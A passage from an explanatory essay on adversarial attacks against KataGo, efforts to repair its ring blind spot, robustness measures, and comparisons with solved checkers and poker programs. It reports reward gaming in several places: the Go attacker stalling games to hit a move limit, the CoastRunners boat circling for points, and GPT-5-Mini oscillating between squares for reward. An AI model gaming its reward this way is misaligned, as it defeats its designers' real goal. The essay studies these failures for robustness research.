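The author also expected that only another top grandmaster could exploit any pattern in Carlsen's play. That seems likely, but nobody can run the experiment. People have blind spots, but nobody has searched one human player for them with anything like 2,223 processor-days of training.

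KataGo lost to a player of roughly novice strength, from positions that a person with a few months' experience might have saved. For the thought experiment to be comparable, Carlsen would have to make a similar mistake, such as overlooking a simple mating threat every time. The large number of queries also matters less than it first appears, because the attacker needed them only to discover the plan. Pelrine learned it from game records and then used it against a program that the team didn't control.

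### Whether "superhuman" is still the right word

KataGo is plainly superhuman in ordinary play, although the explainer's title suggests that no Go program deserves that description. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a three-game match against KataGo despite a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that he had chosen two stones because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

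Shin won the next two games, the last by 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied KataGo for months, and describes the final game as calm territorial play with little fighting. Shin still said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap. KataGo also wasn't at its strongest. The Go teacher Nate Morse, who calls it "100% superhuman", told Lantz in *go lives* that the organisers hadn't turned on its special mode for handicap games or let it calculate during Shin's turns.

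Yet Pelrine, an amateur, gave a version of KataGo nine handicap stones and won. The two results are compatible because Shin's match tested KataGo against a great player trying to play well, while Pelrine's games tested it against someone who knew where it fails.

A rating can't express this difference. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits has a rating of about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human at the time. They chained together results between different players to get this figure, and they acknowledge that this assumes there are no cycles of strength. Their attacker violates that assumption. The estimate is still a reasonable guide to games against ordinary opponents, but it can't predict the result against Pelrine.

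Adam Gleave, who managed the project, told Scientific American that his team has started saying "typically superhuman". Wu is more precise, describing strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

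## Attempts to repair the weakness in Go programs

After Wang and colleagues discovered the cyclic attack, David Wu began training KataGo on ring positions. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng, Wang and several of Wang's co-authors tested whether this had worked and tried two further repairs of their own.

### Training from hand-made positions

About 14 percent of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches. Wu had already used this method to correct the program's play in the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening. In December 2022 he added handwritten positions with rings, modelled on the attacker's strategy. At first, 0.08 percent of self-play games started from these positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of rings that KataGo misjudged.

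Even a small share of training games that start with a fight over a ring already under way can help. Neither copy of the program would attack a ring in ordinary self-play, so the results of these games are more likely to show whether the ring was safe.

After KataGo had trained for several hundred million more steps, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. But this attacker had learned to beat an older network, so its defeat didn't show that the new network was safe. Wang and colleagues trained it further against KataGo's network of May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against two later networks. The last column of the table compares the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built from, with that used to train KataGo.

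| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attackers that had beaten the December network. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attacker won only 3 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. The researchers then resumed training the attacker from 2023, this time against the May 2024 network, for the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 processor, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the network. The new attacker made KataGo form larger,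 oblong rings and won most of its games.

The ring attacker trained against the December network built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that few other shapes still worked after the network had trained on rings, but they also think it likely that the attacker settled on a narrow plan by chance. Results from the attacker with the larger rings are some evidence for the second explanation. It had never trained against the December network, yet it beat that network in 35 percent of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 percent for the attacker that had.

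Pelrine copied both ring attacks by hand against the December network. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* reports that he failed more than 20 times with the first attack at 512 visits. He then won by making a threat that also captured some valuable stones elsewhere, so it looked like a natural move. With the larger ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

The gift attack relies on the superko rule instead of a ring. Most versions of Go include this rule to prevent endless games. In the form used here, called positional superko, a player may not make a move that recreates any earlier position of the whole board.

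The attacker sets up a shape in which KataGo adds a stone to one of its own and the attacker captures both. KataGo would then like to recapture the stone that took them. The changes in the number of stones on the board would be:

| Move | KataGo's stones | Attacker's stones |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo adds a stone | +1 | 0 |
| The attacker captures two | −2 | +1 |
| KataGo recaptures one | +1 | −1 |
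| Total | 0 | 0 |

The recapture would return the board to its position before the gift, so the superko rule forbids it. The attacker then has time to make a second eye, which saves a group that should have died. Tseng and colleagues find the gift strange because KataGo would gain nothing from it even without the superko rule.

In one game at 512 visits, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It first gave away two stones at move 206, which did no harm. At move 344 it gave away two more next to a dead group at the top of the board. The attacker captured the stones and made the group safe at move 347. KataGo repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

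KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, Wu reports that varying the superko rule in these positions didn't change the network's predictions. He explains that the choice of superko rule hardly ever affects the best move. Similar shapes come up in normal games, but with a different move order that makes the gift harmless. His best guess is that the network learned from those cases that the gift is always harmless.

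The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The attacker's win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the gift attack against KataGo at one visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. He built the shapes easily, but KataGo didn't play the gift. The researchers think the attack works only if the search rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't explore it enough to find the reply, and that a person can't control this balance precisely.

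During training, the gift attacker learned to prolong many games with repeated captures until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the software scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it could win this way in positions it would lose if play continued. They began to count these games as defeats, with a reward of −1, and the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 percent. Because the reward also depended on the score, a heavy ordinary defeat could bring a reward as low as −1.35, so stalling may still have been the better choice in some games. The attacker stopped stalling when the researchers lowered the reward for it to −1.6.

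### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu added new positions only after somebody had found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated this cycle, starting with the original attacker and the 2022 KataGo network it had beaten. They trained the program against the attacker until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds.

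In each round of defence, the program played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so a self-play game provided twice as many examples of moves as a game against the attacker. The share of examples from self-play was therefore

(82 × 2) / (82 × 2 + 18 × 1) = 0.90

The researchers chose this share of self-play data after trial runs. The program often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play provided 80 percent of the data or less, and it took longer to learn to resist the attacker when self-play provided 95 percent or more.

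In every round, the program soon won more than 95 percent of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier attackers. It rarely reached 100 percent, though, even against attackers that play very badly apart from their one trick.

The ninth attacker, trained after the last round of defence, beat the final program in 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Training this attacker took 26 percent as much compute as training the program, if the program's total includes the eight attackers used to train it. The ninth attacker also won 36 percent of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had not trained against, so the two programs shared some weaknesses despite their different defences.

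An outside attacker wouldn't have the program's intermediate versions to practise on. To imitate this, the researchers trained a new attacker, starting from a version of the original attacker that hadn't yet learned to use rings. The new attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits with less than 5 percent of the program's compute, and it too used rings.

The rings contain bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a narrow gap. An opponent normally can't cut a joint, because the owner can answer a move in one half of the gap by playing in the other half. At the end of the attack, the attacker plays in one of these gaps. The program gives the usual answer, which leaves the entire ring with one liberty, and the attacker captures it. The program could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many attacking stones that had one liberty left.

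More search defended well against this attacker, which won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits. A second fresh attacker won 91 percent at 512 visits but 5 percent at 4,096. The original attacker had won 97 percent at 4,096 visits against the undefended network. Nine rounds of training therefore seem to have made a strong attack much harder to find from scratch.

It is less clear how long this protection would last. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a plan that worked against deep search, so an attacker that has stopped improving may still find one later. The ninth attacker's success also proves that the final program has weaknesses at 65,536 visits, whether or not a fresh attacker would find them.

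The defence made the program somewhat weaker in normal games. At 4,096 visits, the undefended network won 66 percent of games against the final defended one. The researchers estimate a loss of 107 rating points, which still leaves the program far stronger than any human. They accepted the loss because robustness was their priority, whereas Wu has to preserve KataGo's strength for people who use it to study normal games.

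### A transformer in place of convolutions

The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Wu had suggested that convolutions lead the network to count a ring's liberties more than once. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them, not only from neighbouring points. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers hoped this would help with patterns too large for a convolution to cover at once.

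The contrast with KataGo is only partial. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that one of his first improvements to the AlphaZero design let the network gather information from the whole board within a single layer. The network became much stronger, but it still misjudged rings.

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's training method but replaced the convolutional part of its network with a 16-layer transformer. They trained it only on games against itself, using the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 GPU. With 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was 3,863, just below 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached. With 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3,974.

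Games against people broadly support these estimates. The program reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* describes the loss, in which Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger opening and took a clear early lead. KataGo had learned to handle this opening from hand-made positions that the researchers didn't have. Li agreed to avoid it in the next game, and the program won. Hand-made positions can evidently repair a weakness that self-play leaves, at least in an opening that experts know well.

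The original attacker won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer program at 512 visits without further training. After more training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at 65,536 visits and found this the easiest of his attacks on the defended programs.

A small example confirms that rings are the problem. The researchers built a position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning, but the program, using 512 visits, gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the program correctly favored Black and gave White a 1.7 percent chance. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the original position correctly.

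In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one commenter thought the attack on the transformer looked different from the earlier ones and might exploit a separate weakness. Wu advised against reading much into the difference, because training puts little pressure on an attacker to find other plans once one works. An experiment supports him, since the attacker trained against the transformer also easily beat a convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues had trained with the same settings.

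As training continued, both programs became stronger at ordinary Go and more vulnerable to the original attacker. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower level of strength, so the transformer may have helped slightly. Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's network, which combined convolutions and transformer layers. It was more robust on a set of ring positions but still made mistakes.

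These results show that the weakness can occur without convolutions. Convolutions may still contribute to KataGo's errors, and a much deeper transformer might avoid the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but all the programs they tested had learned by self-play, so the experiment can't separate the effects of self-play from those of a more general limit of neural networks.

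### Three ways to measure the repairs

Whether the repairs count as progress depends on the meaning of robustness, for which Tseng and colleagues give three definitions.

The first is human robustness. A program is human-robust if an all-knowing observer watching it play could never find moments to hand its decisions to a person with ordinary skill at Go and get a substantially better result. The person must achieve that result consistently and intentionally, without hindsight. All the defended programs fail this test, because an amateur who took over in time could capture the small group inside the ring or avoid giving away the two stones.

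This standard is demanding because the observer calls on the person only when the program is about to make a mistake. The same person would lose badly playing the whole game. But the test suits anyone who wants to replace people with a program and needs to know whether it will make mistakes that people wouldn't.

The second definition, training-compute robustness, is the cost of producing a successful attacker. For a program π and a number p between 0 and 1, it is

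R(π, p) = the smallest C(σ) for which σ wins at least a share 1 − p of games against π

where C(σ) is the compute needed to train the attacker σ, which may use no more compute per move than the program does. Nobody can try every possible training method, so each successful attack gives only an upper limit. At p = ½, the compute used to train the program itself is already an upper limit, because an equally good program would win half the games.

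By this measure, KataGo has improved somewhat. The attacker with larger rings took 3,671 processor-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original attacker, and it won fewer games at 4,096 visits. But most of that total went into the 2023 attacker, and anyone who already has that attacker needs only the last 293 processor-days.

The measure is less informative for the transformer. Training its attacker took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer itself, mainly because that total includes the original attacker's training. The extra training alone took 409 processor-days, still close to the transformer's 563. The experiment shows that the transformer has the weakness, but not that an attacker can find it with little compute.

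The third definition, inference-compute robustness, measures how quickly a program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program searches more. For comparison, the researchers let each program play a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The gift attacker and the two fresh attackers lose their advantage fairly quickly as the program's search increases. Against the strongest ring attackers, however, the program needs more search than it would to beat its own copy. Running KataGo with thousands of visits is therefore a good remedy for some of the attacks but not all.

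### Why the repairs don't carry over

Tseng and colleagues blame the failure of the repairs on defences that don't generalise well from the attacks in training to new ones, and on training that isn't varied enough to make up for this. Most of the attacks that succeeded after the repairs still used rings. A person who knew how to defeat one of these attacks could almost certainly defeat the others, but a program that had learned to resist one often lost to another.

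Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* explains why there are so many variations. The ring may be large or small and may have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and each group may have many or few liberties. Suppose there are five sizes of ring, three kinds of eye, three conditions for the inner group, and four levels of liberties for each of the two groups. That already makes

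5 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 720

kinds of position. Real games have more features than this, and a small change in one of them can reverse the result. An attacker needs to find only one kind that the program misjudges, so nine rounds of training may leave most of them untouched.

Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much, but they come up often enough in self-play for the program to learn them reasonably well. Wu told Go Magic that people can usually understand the idea of a ring after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation.

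Training on more attacks might still work, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. Defending against an attack that has stopped changing takes little computation, but finding the attacks is difficult. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 processor-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defences. The researchers therefore recommend looking for faster ways to train varied attackers. They also suggest letting the program continue to learn while someone is attacking it.

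Training with adversaries is harder still in cooperative games, because an attacker rewarded for its partner's failure can sabotage the shared task, which teaches the partner nothing useful. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* by allowing an adversary to play only in ways that would be sensible with some possible partner. They tested the method on cooperative games and on games in which the players' interests partly conflict, but not on Go, so it is unknown whether it would help Go programs with rings.

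### KataGo since 2024

The most recent measured attacks on KataGo appear to be those on its May 2024 network. That network wasn't the strongest even then, because the KataGo project had just begun to release a series of larger ones. The researchers didn't test the larger networks, which would have required changes to their software.

The latest KataGo network listed on its website in 2026 had trained on about 5.9 billion positions, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network, according to the counts in the networks' names. If Wu still includes ring positions in training, the newer network will have trained on many more of them. But KataGo also became stronger and received more of this training between May 2023 and May 2024, and new attackers still beat it.

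The release notes collected under KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental feature, off by default, that stores what a search has found. If a user follows a line of play until the search finds a move it had missed, KataGo is then more likely to find that move from earlier positions. The feature helps people who already suspect a mistake, since the user still has to look in the right place first.

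In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, promises in its announcement *Transformers are here* that they will bring significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. No one seems to have published a study of an attacker trained against these networks. The older transformer program was also strong at ordinary Go but still lost to rings, so better analysis is little evidence that the new networks are safe.

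Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the training examples can't cover every unusual combination of ring, eyes and liberties.

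## Where exact feedback has produced play that holds up

Exact feedback can produce robust play, despite the failed repairs in Go. Researchers have built programs for checkers and one form of poker that opponents cannot exploit, or can exploit only by a tiny, known amount. Some of AlphaZero's developers argue that reward is all a learning program needs.

### The argument that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and abilities such as perception, language and planning all serve to maximise reward. They don't think the reward has to be well chosen, because the abilities come from the difficulty of the environment and many different rewards could produce them. One of their examples is a program that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. In a world as complex as ours, doing this well might require understanding tides, using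 tools, persuading people to help and even founding a company.

Earlier researchers had treated Go's openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and found it hard to combine the solutions. AlphaZero's only feedback was the result of each game, and it learned all of these together, along with skills that nobody had managed to formalise, such as balancing influence against territory. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver recalls that AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over centuries. It then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study and use.

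*Reward is enough* also argues that a program facing many opponents, without knowing in advance how each will play, earns the most reward by choosing moves that work against all of them. It may have to randomise. Silver and colleagues compare this with a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. They point out that maximising reward can earn more than an equilibrium policy because it takes advantage of opponents' mistakes.

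Pursuing that extra profit can make play less safe. Meta's program Diplodocus plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk. When it played Germany, it built a navy and left its western border weak. The expert Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that this was extremely effective, but only because most French players didn't attack. An opponent who had prepared for Diplodocus would presumably have attacked.

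KataGo's defeats don't refute the hypothesis, though. Silver and colleagues argue that a program that keeps learning must eventually acquire any ability it repeatedly needs in its environment. KataGo hardly ever needed to defend a large ring in self-play, and it stops learning once training ends. Silver and colleagues also don't guarantee how fast a program will learn, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

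### Rewards grounded in the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the argument to programs that act in the real world. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, as when an expert rates a cake recipe without anyone baking it. A program trained this way can't discover anything better than the expert can appreciate. They want grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, someone could eat the cake and report whether it was good, or a program that teaches a language could be rewarded based on the pupil's exam results.

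Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs like AlphaZero succeeded on closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward but never extended that success to open-ended ones. They propose a neural network that combines grounded signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would correct the combination over time, much as people change the targets they set for one another when they notice somebody gaming them. Silver and Sutton add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

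A grounded reward can still be the wrong one. The points in CoastRunners came from the game itself rather than from human judgement, but the boat still circled to collect them. The result of a Go game is grounded and correct, but training on it didn't teach KataGo to defend rings of stones. Correcting a reward also requires somebody to notice the problem, and KataGo had been public for years before anyone exploited its weakness.

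### A proof for checkers

Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their proof includes a strategy that gets at least a draw with either colour, whatever the opponent does.

"Checkers Is Solved" describes how researchers worked on the game from both its start and its end. From the end, they settled every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on. Play from each position leads either to one they had already settled or to a repetition, which is a draw, so they never had to estimate who was winning. This gave them the true result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. In one of these, forcing the win takes 279 moves, counting both players' moves.

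Chess programmers have built similar tables, which are complete for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A program that looks up its moves in such a table plays those endings perfectly, but the tables don't cover the earlier parts of a game, which starts with 32 pieces.

For the earlier part of a checkers game, Schaeffer and colleagues searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in their tables. To prove that a player can always draw, they had to find only one good move at each of that player's turns, but they had to answer every possible reply. If each player has b moves to choose from and the game lasts d turns, this reduces the search in the best case from about

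b^d to b^(d/2)

positions. With 8 moves per turn and 20 turns, that is a reduction from about 10¹⁸ to about 10⁹. The whole forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps, so the proof covers every situation that matters while leaving out nearly all the positions that exist.

The researchers' playing program, Chinook, guided the search with estimates of who was ahead. At first they treated any sufficiently high estimate as a win, then raised the threshold repeatedly until only proven results counted. KataGo's search also starts from estimates, but most of them are still estimates when it has to choose a move.

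Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency and had some of the computations verified independently. They argue that a single wrong value 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall result. This argument supports the draw more than it supports the strategy, because an opponent who knew of the wrong value might be able to steer the game towards it.

### Minimising regret in poker

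The checkers proof came from search, not learning. A method closer to self-play solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) describe the game as "essentially" solved by their program, Cepheus.

Their method is a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. Regret is the amount a player would have gained by choosing a different action. Two copies of the program start with arbitrary policies and repeat these steps:

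1. At each decision point, the program calculates what every action would have earned against the other copy's current policy, and subtracts what its own policy earned there.
2. It adds the difference to a running total for that action.
3. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the program plays rock against paper and earns −1. Paper would have earned 0, which is 1 more, and scissors would have earned 1, which is 2 more, so the totals are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the program plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

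The method is "counterfactual" because it evaluates each decision as if the player had been trying to reach it, even if the player's policy avoids it. This addresses KataGo's problem with rings, which its copies rarely attacked in self-play. With this method, a copy that never attacks still calculates how well an attack would have done. If attacking would have been better, the copy starts attacking, and the other copy has to learn to defend.

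The totals also limit how exploitable the program can be. Suppose that after many rounds, player 1 could have earned at most ε₁ more per round by using the best single policy throughout, and player 2 at most ε₂ more. Player 1's best single policy is a best response to the average of everything player 2 has played, and the same holds the other way round. Whatever one player earned the other lost, so when the two inequalities are added, the actual earnings cancel:

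exploitability(average policy of player 1) + exploitability(average policy of player 2) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

Total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero and exploitability must shrink with it. Plain self-play has no such guarantee, because it can cycle.

Cepheus used a faster version called CFR+, which Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) analyse in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so the program tries an action again as soon as it becomes useful, even if it has done badly for a long time. Every round went through the whole game, which has about 14 trillion decision points after equivalent ones are merged. The computation took 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

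The researchers kept the players' latest policies rather than the averages, so the inequality above doesn't cover the finished program, Cepheus. But they could calculate a best response to it exactly, and found that its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

In the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling explains how small this is. He imagines someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always makes the best possible choice against Cepheus. That comes to about 61.3 million hands, with an expected profit of

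61.3 million × 0.000986 ≈ 60,000 big blinds

But luck matters too. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the total has one of

5 × √(61.3 million) ≈ 39,000 big blinds

The perfect opponent's expected profit is about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so it has roughly a 6 percent chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. The researchers had decided to call the game essentially solved if this chance was at least 5 percent.

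When the public could play Cepheus online, it also won 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the top fifth of regular visitors. Professionals commonly aim for about 50 thousandths against weaker players.

### Poker programs that would have done better to fold

Matches against other programs would not have revealed Cepheus's advantage. When its developers played their older programs against it, most lost by small margins, although a best response would have beaten many of them heavily. Their 2009 program did better against Cepheus than its predecessors had, but it was easier to exploit.

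The gap between match results and exploitability is much larger in no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet. That gives the game more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for anyone to calculate an exact best response. The leading programs of the time solved a smaller game, with similar hands grouped together and only a few bet sizes allowed, then translated real situations into it.

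In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested several of these programs against a simple opponent called local best response. It can query the program's policy, and it keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. After each of the program's actions, local best response multiplies each probability by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

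To choose its own action, the opponent assumes that nobody will bet again after the program's next reply. If it has nothing to call, a bet of size a is then worth

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a]

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the opponent's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10, the bet is 10, f is one half and w is 0.3. The bet is worth 4.5, so it pays to bet with a weak hand.

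This is a crude way to play poker, but it follows the rules, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the matches between the top three programs were all decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-place programs and two older competition programs against local best response. These programs lost more than three big blinds per hand, over a hundred times the margins between the top three. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand, the average of the two forced bets. The winner's developers couldn't take part in time, but Lisý and Bowling expected that program to be highly exploitable as well.

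They attribute more of the losses to grouping similar hands than to restricting bet sizes. These programs used the right kind of algorithm, but on a version of the game that left out differences an opponent could exploit.

Local best response can also miss weaknesses, so a program that does well against it may still be easy to beat. Against a player who always calls, the true best response wins 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34, or 49 when it bet only in the last two of the four betting rounds. When Lisý and Bowling let it only fold or call, it won nothing.

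People can also miss exploitable weaknesses. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that his team gave the players a log each evening of every hand Libratus had held. Players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's hands, yet even with this extra information the professionals lost. They would have had a good chance of spotting any easily exploited habit, but a log of past hands contains much less information than the full policy, which local best response can query.

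### Aiming at an equilibrium in Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the other's flag. Each side has about 10⁶⁶ possible arrangements. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained a program called DeepNash to approximate a Nash equilibrium. They couldn't minimise exploitability directly because that requires estimating a best response during training, which is intractable in a game this large.

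Ordinary self-play can circle around an equilibrium without settling on it. To prevent this, DeepNash's training changes the reward r for a move a to

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

where π is the current policy, π_ref is a fixed reference policy and η sets the strength of the change. A player loses reward for making a move more often than the reference policy does. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the game remains zero-sum. This damps the circling until the policies settle. The policy they settle on becomes the next reference, and training repeats the process.

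For simple games where the players each choose one action at the same time, these steps provably lead to an equilibrium of the original game. In Stratego, a neural network only approximates each step. Perolat and colleagues also filter out unlikely moves and obvious mistakes when DeepNash plays, which takes its play further from the policy the theory describes.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the online platform Gravon, which put it in third place. It also won over 97 percent of its games against earlier programs. Perolat and colleagues describe it as robust against opponents who try to exploit it. The method gives some reason to believe this, but nobody can confirm it by calculating DeepNash's exploitability. The no-limit poker programs had also done well in matches.

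### What Go lacks

Researchers solved checkers and limit hold'em with methods that aim at the worst case and cover every situation an opponent could bring about, and they could check the results.

| Program | Aims at the worst case | Situations covered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers solution | Yes | Every possible reply | Proof |
| Cepheus | Yes | Every decision point | Exact exploitability |
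| No-limit programs of 2016 | Yes, in a simplified game | Groups of similar hands, a few bet sizes | Lower bound from a simple opponent |
| DeepNash | Yes, in theory | Those that arise in self-play | Match results |
| KataGo | Partly | Those that arise in self-play or from custom positions | Lower bound from trained attackers |

KataGo's search accounts for the worst case to some extent, because it looks for the opponent's best replies. But it relies on the network to evaluate them, and the network is trained to be right on average. Training against attackers addresses the worst case more directly, but it covered only known attacks, and new ones still won.

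Full coverage is infeasible in Go, which has more than 10¹⁴⁹ times as many legal positions as checkers. Checkers also gets simpler as play goes on, because forced captures soon leave few pieces on the board. A Go board fills up, so there is no small set of endings to work backwards from. The form of regret minimisation used for Cepheus stores a total for every action at every decision point, and no computer could hold that many totals for Go. Replacing them with a neural network would save memory but lose the guarantee.

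Checking a Go program for weaknesses is also much harder than checking a poker program. Local best response needs no training, so a poker developer can run it on each new version of a program. A Go developer has to train an attacker first, which can take thousands of processor-days, and if the attacker fails, the program may still have weaknesses.

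## Whether the Go failures are specification gaming or failures of robustness

Whether KataGo's defeats belong in the same category as the circling boat in CoastRunners depends on which objective we examine. The fault could lie in the reward KataGo trained on, in the gap between that reward and its developers' aim, in the attacker's reward, or in what KataGo's network learned about the board.

### KataGo lost by its own reward

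On the simplest reading, KataGo's losses to attackers aren't specification gaming, because each loss counts as −1 under the reward it trained on, and its developers didn't want those losses either.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this distinction into a set of small test games. Each game has a reward, which the program receives, and a performance function, which measures what the designers want and is hidden from the program. The paper calls it a specification problem when the two differ, and a robustness problem when they are identical but the program still fails. It lists reward gaming among the specification problems and adversaries among the robustness problems.

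*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models. In one game, Boat Race, the player is supposed to follow arrows around a circuit. GPT-5-Mini, which saw the grid and the available moves but no description of the goal, collected reward by moving back and forth between two squares without going around the circuit. It earned high reward but performed poorly, whereas KataGo's reward and performance were both low in the games it lost.

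This reading also explains why rewording the win condition can't fix the cyclic attack. The attacker really does capture the ring, and it usually wins by dozens of points, far more than the usual difference between scoring rules. Wang and colleagues also treat the defeats as a failure of robustness. They point out that Go is a contest between opponents, so good average results should predict good worst-case results, but they conclude that greater capability doesn't always bring enough robustness.

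### Beating a copy instead of being hard to beat

The case for calling the defeats specification gaming starts with KataGo's opponent in training. The result of a game is exact, but it depends on the opponent, which in self-play was a copy of KataGo. If the developers wanted a program that is hard to beat, then "beat your current self" was only a stand-in for that aim, used because a computer can measure it, just as the boat's points were a stand-in for racing. KataGo became extremely good at beating its current self, but an attacker of roughly novice strength then showed that it was not hard to beat.

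Nobody seems to have published this argument about KataGo in this form, but its main premise, that the training environment is part of the specification, comes from Krakovna and colleagues. They also argue that when a program exploits a simulator bug, the underlying problem is a false assumption, often about a detail the designer never considered. In self-play, the false assumption would be that any plan capable of beating the program will eventually appear in its own games.

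One objection to calling the Go failures specification gaming is that the boat earned points by circling, while KataGo never earned a win by leaving a ring undefended. Its training rarely penalized that mistake. KataGo may still have had a weak incentive to make it, because training removed many of the cautious moves that had happened to save large groups, and counting a ring's liberties correctly would take network capacity that is more useful elsewhere in self-play.

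It's also unclear whether KataGo was meant to be hard to beat. Many people use it to review ordinary games, in which large rings hardly ever appear, and self-play results were a good stand-in for how well it does that. If every gap in training counts as a faulty specification, then the failures of the Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle and the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin count too, and the term no longer distinguishes a bad reward from a bad choice of levels or opponents.

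### When a reward is hackable

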